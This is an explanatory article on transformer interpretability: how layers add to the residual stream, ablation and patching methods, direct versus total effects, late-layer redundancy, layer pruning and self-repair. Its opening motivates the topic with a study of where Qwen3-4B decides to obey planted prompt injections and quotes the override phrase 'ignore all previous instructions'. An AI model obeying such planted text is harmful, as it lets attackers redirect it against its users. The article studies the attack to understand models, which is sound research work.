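# Redundancy across the late layers of transformer language models, and what it takes to support a single-layer causal claim

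## How a transformer's layers add to one running state, and how a layer's effect is tested

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and close to a hundred in some large ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of such a network do, and their papers often tie a behaviour to one layer.

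A recent example concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text such as "ignore all previous instructions" in a model's input. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B for the place that determines whether the model follows the planted instructions, and concluded that "Layer 24 is the critical relay point". This is a single-layer causal claim, meaning a claim that one named layer produces, holds or decides a given behaviour.

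The obvious check is to delete layer 24, run the model again and see whether the attacks still work. Whether that tests the claim depends on what "layer 24" refers to and on what the twelve layers after it do once it is gone.

### From text to scores

The model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one (a list of 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B). This vector, called the embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

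A layer has two parts. The first, attention, consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. For position i, a head assigns a weight to every position up to and including i. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then mixes the vectors x at those positions and multiplies the mix by a fixed matrix W:

output at position i = W (Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + Aᵢᵢxᵢ)

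The weights A depend on the text because the head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from each candidate position. The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

Most later work uses the picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In that picture the residual stream does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from it, in the field's shorthand, and "writes" by adding a vector back. Let zₖ be the residual stream after layer k, aₖ the summed output of that layer's heads and mₖ the output of its MLP. Then

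zₖ = zₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

and, after the last of n layers,

zₙ = z₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where z₀ is the embedding. The sum is simple, but its terms depend on one another. Layer 30 computes its output from a state that already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 29, so a change to an early term can alter every later one. And whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

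To predict the next token, the model first normalises the final state at the last position. Most recent models do this by dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size, σ, and rescaling each entry by a learned factor. GPT-2, which is older but still widely studied, also subtracts the average entry first. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities.

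Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Researchers therefore often measure the logit margin, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a competing answer. With a margin of 2, the right answer is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the competing one.

Because the final state is a sum, the margin is one too. Let w be the unembedding row for the right answer minus the row for the competitor, with the learned rescaling folded in. Then

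margin = w·zₙ / σ = (w·z₀ + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + … + w·aₙ + w·mₙ) / σ

Each attention part and MLP has its own share of the margin as long as σ doesn't change. But σ depends on the whole final state, and so on every term. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) therefore fix σ at its value in the undisturbed run.

Some newer models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes an architecture with several parallel residual streams, which the model mixes at each step using matrices it computes from the text. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on a design in which each part's input is a learned, weighted mixture of earlier outputs. In such models, a layer's output reaches later layers with a weight that varies from text to text, and "delete the layer" needs a new definition. The GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Mistral models, used in much of the work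 on ablation, keep the plain sum.

### The state after a layer and the layer's own contribution

"At layer 24" can mean two different vectors. One is z₂₄, the residual stream after layer 24. It is the sum of 49 terms: the embedding, 24 attention outputs and 24 MLP outputs. The other is what layer 24 itself adds, a₂₄ + m₂₄, which is two terms. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) writes a contribution of this second kind as a difference between successive states, which for a whole layer gives

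contribution of layer 24 = z₂₄ − z₂₃

A transformer's running state is like a bank balance. The balance after the 24th entry reflects every deposit and withdrawal so far, though the 24th entry itself may be only a small purchase.

Experimenters can intervene on the running state or on what a layer adds to it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, replaces the whole residual stream after a layer in one experiment and only that layer's attention output in another. Wen and colleagues also did both, and their main intervention replaces the state z₂₄ at the last token of the prompt. Deleting layer 24 instead sets a₂₄ + m₂₄ to zero, so layer 25 receives z₂₃ unchanged, including any relevant signal the first 23 layers had already written.

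So deletion would test a claim about the layer's contribution, while the published evidence is mainly about the state. Wen and colleagues are careful about this distinction, describing layer 24 as a point of leverage and saying that the model need not first compute its decision there. Some other papers also make their claims about the state from the start. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe and located the choice of move "in the late-layer state". Shortening that to "the late layers choose the move" would turn a claim about the state into one about the layers' contribution.

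An intervention on z₂₄ at only the last token position leaves the residual stream at all earlier positions unchanged, so attention heads in layers 25 to 36 can still read information from those positions.

### A standard test case: the IOI task

Much of what researchers know about these interventions comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to finish "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The natural measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

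The task can be solved in three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues matched groups of heads to these steps. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move that signal to the last position, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John". Name-mover heads at the last position then put most of their attention weight on "Mary" and copy that name into the residual stream, in a direction that raises its logit.

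The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero, so these heads are in the tenth and eleventh of the twelve layers. That makes them late-layer components, where "late" means roughly the last third of a model. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, write in the opposite direction and lower the score of the right name.

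Researchers still use the task because it is easy to control. As *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out, the right answer is a single token, and an experimenter can vary names, places and sentence patterns one at a time.

### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on another prompt. The three methods measure slightly different things.

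Zero ablation is the closest to deletion. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe it as completely eliminating a head's contribution. But zero is an arbitrary value. If a head normally writes a constant vector plus a small part that depends on the text, later layers may rely on the constant, and zeroing the head removes it too. The damage then reflects an input that later layers never received in training.

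Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name appears but kept the information that a name belongs in that position.

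Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. The replacement is a vector the component does produce, but it carries content from that other prompt. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts to average out this noise.

The three ablations can give very different results for the same head, so a result is hard to interpret without the replacement value. Suppose a name-mover head adds 1.5 to the margin of "Mary" over "John". On prompts with unrelated names it adds 0.1 on average, and on the mirrored prompt, where Mary gives John the drink, it adds −1.5. Zero ablation then reduces the head's contribution by 1.5, mean ablation by 1.4, and resampling from the mirrored prompt by 3.0. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all such replacements on one scale, where +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on a contrasting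 prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. On that scale the three ablations are at 0, about 0.07 and −1.

Activation patching generalises the last of these methods by copying a component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the activity, then runs the second while overwriting one component's activity with the saved version, and measures how the logits for the two cities change. Patching can reveal only the components that process a difference between the prompts. Both of these are English sentences about a landmark's location, so this pair will not find the parts that handle English. To find those, the experimenter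 could pair the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it.

Patching has two directions. Call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and its altered partner corrupted.

- *Corrupting one part of a clean run* (noising) inserts activity from the corrupted run. If the behaviour breaks, the part was necessary to maintain it in that setting. Resample ablation is a patch of this kind.
- *Restoring one part of a corrupted run* (denoising) inserts activity from the clean run. If the behaviour returns, the inserted activity was sufficient to bring it back, given everything else in that run.

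Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric, and that a component can pass one test and fail the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, also includes both as patching modes, using noising to test necessity and denoising to test sufficiency.

The claim about layer 24 is based on a restoring experiment. Wen and colleagues took runs in which Qwen3-4B complied with an attack and replaced the state with the average state from runs in which it had resisted. Deleting the layer is a corrupting experiment, so it tests something different from the original experiment and also changes a different vector.

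### Direct and total effect

An experimenter who ablates a component must also choose whether the later components keep their outputs from the original run or compute new ones from the altered residual stream.

The direct effect is what a component adds to the answer's score with everything after it held fixed. For a component with output c it is the component's share of the margin:

direct effect = w·c / σ

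*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines the direct effect this way for the logit of the correct next token. Replacing c with c′ while freezing all later outputs and σ changes the margin by w·(c′ − c) / σ. If the replacement contributes nothing to the margin, the drop in the margin equals the direct effect. Only components at the last token position have a direct effect on the next prediction, since information from any other position must first pass through an attention head.

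Papers differ in what they freeze. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which freezes the other attention heads but lets the MLPs recompute. The "direct" effects they report on the logits therefore include a head's effects through later MLPs.

The total effect is the change in the answer's score when an experimenter alters a component and everything after it may respond:

total effect = margin (c replaced by c′, later components recomputed) − margin (undisturbed run)

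An ordinary ablation experiment measures this quantity. The difference between this quantity and the frozen version is the indirect effect, which runs through later components.

In a toy model with three layers and a fixed σ of 1, the margin of "Mary" over "John" is 3.0, of which 0.2 comes from the embedding, 0.3 from layer 1, 1.5 from layer 2 and 1.0 from layer 3. Zeroing out layer 2 while freezing layer 3 lowers the margin by 1.5, which is layer 2's direct effect. If layer 3 is allowed to recompute and depends on layer 2's output, its own contribution might also fall, say to 0.4. The margin would then be 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9. The total effect is a drop of 2.1, of which 0.6 is indirect.

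McGrath and colleagues explain why one would expect a useful layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect. Ablating the layer removes what it wrote toward the answer, and may also break later components that needed its output, which should add to the damage. The formulas do not guarantee this, because they do not require layer 3 in this example to contribute less once layer 2 is gone. If layer 3 had contributed 2.0 instead of 0.4, the margin would have fallen by only 0.5, and an experimenter who looked only at the total effect would have concluded that layer 2 mattered little. In real language models, total effects are often smaller than direct ones.

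## Why late layers carry overlapping information

Ablating a late layer often reduces performance less than its direct effect would suggest. One likely reason is that late layers are redundant, meaning that they overlap in the information they carry and in what they add. But researchers use "redundancy" for at least four different things and often cite a measurement of one as evidence for another.

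### Four meanings of redundancy

- *Persistence.* What one layer wrote is still in the residual stream many layers later. Researchers observe this when the states after successive layers are similar, or when a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activity) succeeds at many layers.
- *Duplicate writing.* Several layers each add the same information. To detect this, an experimenter has to compare the layers' contributions, zₖ − zₖ₋₁, and not the states. The name movers in GPT-2 small are an example, since heads in two different layers copy "Mary" into the stream.
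- *Dispensability.* The model does about as well on some test without the layer. Only removing the layer and running the test can show this.
- *Backup.* A component matters more once another component has gone. Seeing this takes two measurements of the same component, one in the intact model and one after the other component's removal.

None of these implies the others. Suppose layer 1 writes the answer and the next 31 layers add nothing relevant. The answer persists in every later state, but only layer 1 wrote it, so deleting that layer removes the answer. Or suppose three layers write the same thing, each adding 1.0 to the margin of the right answer, while the rest of the model subtracts 2.5. Removing any one of the three takes the margin from 0.5 to −0.5, so the model gets the answer wrong.

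A layer that only closes brackets in computer code is dispensable on a history quiz, even though no other layer duplicates its work or compensates when it is removed. A backup component may contribute nothing to the answer until the main component is removed, and then recover only a third of the loss. In that case, the two components did not duplicate each other's work in the intact model, and the main component was not dispensable.

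When two parts of a model do the same job, each can also look unnecessary. Kadem and Zheng describe how removing either one has a small effect, while removing both has a large one.

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) already used "redundant" loosely in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, applying it both to similar layers and to layers with enough information for a given task. But they warned that two layers with the same task information need not be identical or represent it in the same way.

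### How a running sum makes states look alike

The states after two layers can overlap heavily even when the layers' contributions do not overlap at all. Similarity between states is usually measured by cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream. Leaving out the embedding, the stream has length √k after k layers by Pythagoras, and the cosine between the states after layer j and a later layer k is √(j/k). This is 0.98 for layers 24 and 25, and still 0.71 for layers 16 and 32.

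Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, turned this observation into a baseline. They define the effective depth of a model with L layers as

effective depth = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) r(k)), summed over k from 1 to L − 1

where r(k) is the average similarity between states k layers apart. If the states were all unrelated, the effective depth would be L, and if they were all the same it would be 1. The similarity measure here is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same collection of texts and ignores rotations. With contributions of equal size that have nothing in common, the formula works out to 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. So a 32-layer model in which every layer wrote something new would have an effective depth of 1.94.

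Llama-3.1-8B has a measured effective depth of about 1.5, which is fairer to compare with its baseline of 1.94 than with its 32 layers. Of the 16 models in the study, 15 fell below their baselines, typically by 20–44%, and the remaining model did too after a correction for unusually large activations. Versions of the same architectures with random weights had similarly low effective depths, so most of the similarity between layers comes from the architecture rather than from training.

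Gahtan and colleagues recalculated the baseline with each model's actual contribution sizes, but the gap below it remained. The gap disappeared only when they also included the measured similarity between contributions. They conclude that the gap mostly reflects correlated contributions and is not evidence of unused layers. Correlated contributions are closer to duplicate writing, though two layers can arrange texts in the same way and still write in different directions.

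### Gradual refinement of a prediction

Late layers may make similar contributions because the second half of a model mostly refines a prediction that is already forming. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) argued this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, using Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, mainly on ten grade-school maths problems.

They first compared each layer's contribution with the stream it joins. The relative size of the contributions drops sharply around the middle of the model and rises again only in the last few layers. Their direction changes at about the same point. Through much of the first half, contributions point partly against the existing stream, which suggests that layers are erasing information. In the second half, contributions point partly along the stream, which suggests that layers are strengthening what is already there.

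Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. The changes were much smaller when the skipped layer was in the second half of the model than in the first. But the later layers mattered about as much as the earlier ones for predicting the next token. When the researchers skipped a late layer only at earlier positions in the text, predictions at later positions barely changed. So the late layers seem to contribute to the current prediction in ways that few other layers build on.

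The logit lens gets a provisional prediction from an intermediate state by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to it, as if it were the last state. These predictions start to approach the model's final prediction around the middle of the network.

Deeper models also seem to spread the same work over more layers. When linear maps were trained from the states of a small Qwen 2.5 model to those of a larger one with more layers, layers matched best at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up the small model corresponded to one halfway up the large model.

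The layer at which refinement begins is less clear. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) applied three criteria to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. For the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B on grade-school maths, contributions switch from erasing to strengthening at layer 30. The distance between the provisional and final predictions falls below half its maximum at layer 40, and the top five tokens don't reach a 30% overlap with the final five until layer 45. Part of this spread comes from the choice of thresholds, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. But the results are evidence against treating everything after layer 30 as only minor refinement, since at layer 40 the top five tokens still mostly differed from the final five.

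A rival account treats the middle layers as a committee. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) compare three ways a model could use its depth:

- Layers could build more and more abstract features, each from the last.
- They could follow a smooth path in small steps, which resembles the refinement account.
- They could make noisy versions of the same correction, whose errors partly cancel.

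If ℓ layers make the same correction with independent errors of variance s², their average has an error variance of s²/ℓ, so doubling the depth halves the variance. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study the effect of scale. They found that the part of the loss due to limited depth varies inversely with depth to the power 1.2 ± 0.3. This fits averaging, but layers that follow a smooth path can also produce a power law. To distinguish the two explanations, they trained small networks to imitate a 128-layer one. The exponent rose toward 3 with enough training when the 128-layer network followed a smooth path, but stayed near 1 when its layers were independent.

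Liu and colleagues also found only weak correlation between the contributions of neighbouring layers, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path. Gahtan and colleagues found correlated contributions, but they used CKA on averages over whole passages, while Liu and colleagues measured angles between contributions at single tokens. Layers that sort texts in the same way but write in different directions would produce both results.

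Under the committee account, a model can lose a middle layer with little harm because many others do similar work. The account does not cover the first and last layers, which in Pythia-410m turn the residual stream by close to 90 degrees, while most middle layers turn it by a small and similar angle. All of these figures are averages over ordinary text or come from a handful of prompts, so a late layer could still matter a great deal in one particular situation. Wen and colleagues say they found such a layer in Qwen3-4B.

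### A growing stream makes each addition relatively small

The growth of the stream is another explanation for the overlap, and it doesn't depend on what the layers compute. Most current models normalise the stream before each attention part and each MLP, an arrangement called Pre-LN. Every part therefore receives an input of about the same size, and at the start of training it writes an output of about the same size. The stream keeps growing as these outputs are added, so each new output turns it less. In the example with right-angled additions of length 1, the second addition turns the stream by 45 degrees. After 100 additions the stream has length 10, and the next addition turns it by only about 6 degrees.

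Training could correct for this by giving later layers larger weights, but most training runs use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the layers' outputs grow with depth, but more slowly than the residual stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) also argues that the additive design makes late layers contribute weakly.

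Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for training in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. Under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the residual stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. When the growth is close to exponential, a late layer behaves almost like an identity map, passing on its input nearly unchanged.

A controlled comparison used two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the normalisation sits. In the Pre-LN model, which normalises the input to each sublayer, removing almost any single layer after the first did little damage. In the Post-LN model, which normalises after each sublayer has added its output, the early layers were easier to remove and the late layers mattered more. The weakness of late layers therefore depends at least partly on where the normalisation sits, and is not a general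 fact about depth.

Sun and colleagues also tried a fix, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. It slowed the growth of the residual stream and lowered the training loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But the growth may be partly useful. *LayerRoPE* (2026) interprets it as a signal of depth that the network learns to express through its normalisation weights.

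### What happens when layers are removed

If late layers barely turn the stream, perhaps a model can do without them. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, built a pruning method on this idea. They score each layer by its Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine between the layer's input and its output:

BIₖ = 1 − mean of (zₖ₋₁·zₖ) / (|zₖ₋₁| |zₖ|)

The method scores each layer by averaging over the tokens in a set of sample texts, then deletes the layers with the lowest scores. Removing 9 of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B this way lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only from 45.4 to 44.0.

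Block Influence measures how much a layer changes the direction of the stream, but even a small change can determine the answer. Suppose the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The cosine between input and output is 100/√(100² + 10²) = 0.995, so the Block Influence is 0.005. Suppose also that the added vector lies exactly along w, the direction that separates the right answer from its competitor. The two answers are then tied before the layer, and the layer produces the whole margin between them. With 2,560 entries per vector, as in Qwen3-4B, and a w of length 1, that margin is about 5 after the final normalisation if later layers add nothing. This makes the right answer about 150 times as probable as the competitor. A perpendicular addition of the same length in a direction that nothing later uses would have the same Block Influence but no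 effect on the answer.

Some recent work still infers from similarity alone that a layer is unimportant. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels layers "idle" when their similarity to neighbouring layers exceeds 95%, as it does for layers 23 to 28 of one model. The layer in the example above would easily exceed that threshold.

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved that a layer can be essential even when its relevance score, based on cosine similarity, is close to zero. For any score above zero, however small, they can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score, and removing that layer reduces accuracy to zero. The layer makes a slight change that later layers amplify.

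A layer's cosine score can be a poor guide to how much removing it damages a real model. Layer 16 of OLMo, a middle layer, has a low cosine score, but removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. The researchers also ranked 28 layers in each of three models by cosine score and by actual damage, and the two rankings disagreed about a layer's exact place in 93.8% of cases. Exact agreement is a strict test, since a random order would fail it 96.4% of the time. By their looser criterion, the cosine ranking was substantially wrong in 53.6% of cases.

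Block Influence still has some value. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) reports that in four Llama and Mistral models, layers that change the residual stream's direction more also have higher Fisher scores, which measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a layer's weights. This result is relevant to choosing which layers to retrain, but it does not predict how much removing a layer would hurt performance, because removal is a much larger change.

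Whether a layer is dispensable also depends on the test. The same pruned Llama 2 7B that nearly kept its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 19.4 to 0.7 on XSum, a summarisation task. Removing 9 layers from a compressed version of the model left its MMLU score unchanged at about 43 but raised its perplexity from 8 to 41. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so the model had become much worse at predicting text.

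Later pruning work found the same split in newer models. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retrained the remaining layers on the full model's answers. The pruned model recovered about 90% of the original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required writing out an answer.

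The damage is worse for models trained to reason at length. In *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) used ShortGPT to remove 7 of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B. The model's average score over five benchmarks fell from 76.7 to 6.2, and its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell to zero.

Men and colleagues suspected that errors accumulate over a long answer. If a damaged model makes an error once in a thousand tokens, it will finish a 5,000-token solution without an error less than 1% of the time. But that can't be the whole explanation, because removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still caused large drops in accuracy when Shrestha and colleagues asked it for simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layer 23 of the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B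 led to many more unbalanced brackets in its code. Without layer 24, Mistral-7B did about as well on the tasks but kept rambling after it had given a valid answer, which an accuracy score doesn't show. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that maths problems depend on a wider range of layers than common-sense questions do.

Lim and colleagues' method, LayerTrim, makes better use of the overlap. It removes as many parameters as deleting seven layers would, but takes them from the MLPs of the 14 layers with the lowest Block Influence. It keeps every layer and all the attention parameters. After this trimming, Qwen3-14B averaged 68.3 on the five benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, choosing the 14 layers by Block Influence gave a score of 57.1, compared with 48.2 for choosing them at random. A low Block Influence score can therefore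 indicate that parts of a layer are removable even when the whole layer is not.

### The last layer as an exception

The growth of the stream is not the whole explanation, because it would make the last layer the easiest to remove. Men and colleagues found the opposite in Llama 2 7B, where removing the last layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its attention raised perplexity to 7.65, and removing only its MLP raised it to 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP works with the unembedding matrix as part of the output step.

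Removing the MLP alone therefore accounts for 4.75 of the 5.77-point rise, and removing the attention alone accounts for 0.05. The remaining 0.97 appears only when both are removed. This is an interaction, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects, and it can occur even within a single layer.

Dalvi and colleagues found a related exception in 2020: the last two layers of their models were much less alike than other neighbouring pairs. Including the late rise in contributions in Llama 3.1 70B and the large final turn in Pythia-410m, four quite different measurements now show the end of the model differing from the layers before it. A general statement about "the late layers" can therefore be true of most of them but not of the last.

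Mixture-of-experts models allow a finer test because each MLP consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) studied OLMoE, which has 16 layers and uses 8 of 64 experts per layer for each token. They removed the active experts one after another, from the highest router weight to the lowest, and measured the rise in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

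In the early and middle layers tested (0, 1, 7, 8 and 9), removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083, which lowered the typical probability of the right token by at most 8%. In layer 15, the last, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, which lowered that probability by about 35%. Layers 10 to 14 were not tested this way, so the results do not show whether tolerance declines gradually or only at the end.

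It is also unclear how far this extends beyond OLMoE, the only model tested with progressive expert removal. A related test, also run on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared the damage from removing the active expert with the highest router weight to the damage from removing the one with the lowest. In OLMoE's last layer, removing the highest-weighted expert did reliably more damage, but neither of the other models showed this effect at any tested layer.

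Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics, such as how often the router selects an expert, and found that none reliably predicted which expert's removal would do more damage. They argue that pruning by such statistics works because almost any choice is harmless in layers this redundant. If so, a successful pruning run is weak evidence that the method identified the unimportant parts.

All of these removal results are total effects, so a small one does not show that the layer contributed little.

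## Self-repair: how much later layers make up for a removed one

A total effect mixes what a component contributed with what later parts of the model did once it was gone. Rushing and Nanda separate the two by subtracting one measurement from the other:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed part's direct effect

Here, "logit" means the correct next token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Suppose an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on this logit. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text reduces its direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model have made up for 60% of the loss.

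The formula also works for the logit margin. In the three-layer toy model, layer 2 had a direct effect of 1.5. Self-repair is 1.0 in the version where removing layer 2 lowered the margin by only 0.5. It is −0.6 in the version where removing it lowered the margin by 2.1, because layer 3 did worse without layer 2's output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. But if the removed part were a head that had been lowering the right token's score, a negative value would mean that later parts had restored some of that reduction.

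Researchers disagree about whether later layers change their output in response to the removal or were already counteracting the removed part, but the formula gives the same number in both cases.

### Whole attention layers in Chinchilla

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the mythical snake that grew new heads when one was cut off. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

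For each prompt, they first ran the model unchanged and recorded the direct effect of every attention part and every MLP on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one layer's whole attention output at the last position with its output on another prompt, let all later parts recompute, and recorded the direct effects again. Compensation is the sum of the changes in the later parts' direct effects. They repeated this for every layer.

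In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 caused the attention in layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer, while the contributions of attention in the other later layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score now lowered it less.

Across all the prompts, the pattern was most regular at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how large it was. The slope of the fitted line measures the size, and it was below 1 at every layer past layer 13. At middle layers, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating an attention layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

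The source of the compensation depended on which layer's attention was removed. For early layers, later attention layers accounted for much of the response. By layer 22 the MLPs mattered more. At layer 23, where compensation was most regular, almost all of the response came from MLPs lowering the answer's score less than before, and hardly any came from other attention heads becoming more important.

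Self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, because this Chinchilla model shows self-repair and DeepMind trained it without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small has backup heads because dropout favors networks with spare components. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training might sometimes break a component and so favor backups in a similar way, but they did not test this.

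### Single heads on ordinary text

Because factual prompts are a narrow kind of text and a whole attention layer is a lot to remove at once, Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and measured the effect on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the varied text the model was trained on. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. A head typically has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they often restricted the analysis to the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

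Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but it was usually partial. The amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens later components restored almost nothing, and on others they restored more than the head had contributed, so the model gave the right token a higher score without the head. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on some tokens, but their size did not predict how much removing the head would change the logit.

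Rushing and Nanda expected single heads to give cleaner results than whole layers, but the heads did not. An experimenter therefore can't use an average, such as the 70% in Chinchilla, to correct the result for a particular prompt. If removing a layer on one prompt lowers the logit by 0.3, the layer's direct effect could have been 0.3, 1.0 or even negative.

Oddly, even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Pythia models run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so the last MLP does not receive the output of the last layer's heads. Only the final normalisation could have compensated for removing one of those heads.

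### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Suppose removing a last-layer head changes the final state z by d, which is the replacement output minus the original output, and changes the normalisation's divisor from σ to σ′. Let w now be the unembedding row for the right token. The logit was w·z/σ and becomes

new logit = w·(z + d) / σ′ = (σ/σ′) × (logit + change in direct effect)

with the direct effect measured at the original σ. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

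change in the logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

If the removal makes the stream smaller, σ/σ′ is greater than 1. The first term then amplifies the logit that the rest of the model has built up, and the second is the loss, slightly enlarged. The amplification is usually larger than the enlargement because the whole logit is usually much bigger than one head's share.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 10, removing it leaves 9.5. If the stream also shrinks by 2%, the model divides by a smaller number and the logit becomes 9.5/0.98 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 and self-repair is 0.19. If the stream shrinks by 5%, the logit is 9.5/0.95 = 10 and the loss disappears. Rushing and Nanda report that removing one last-layer head can shrink the stream by around 5%.

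The residual stream tends to shrink because a head that promotes the right token often writes in the same direction as other components. Removing its output shortens the sum, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. Rushing and Nanda checked this for head 11.2, in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm divisor fell on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though that head had been contributing to it.

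Rescaling multiplies every margin by the same factor, at least in models that only divide by the root-mean-square size, so it can restore the size of a margin but not its sign. If removing a head raises the score of "John" above that of "Mary", no change in σ will reverse the order. An experiment that records only which answer scores higher is therefore unaffected by this kind of repair, but it misses every loss too small to change the order.

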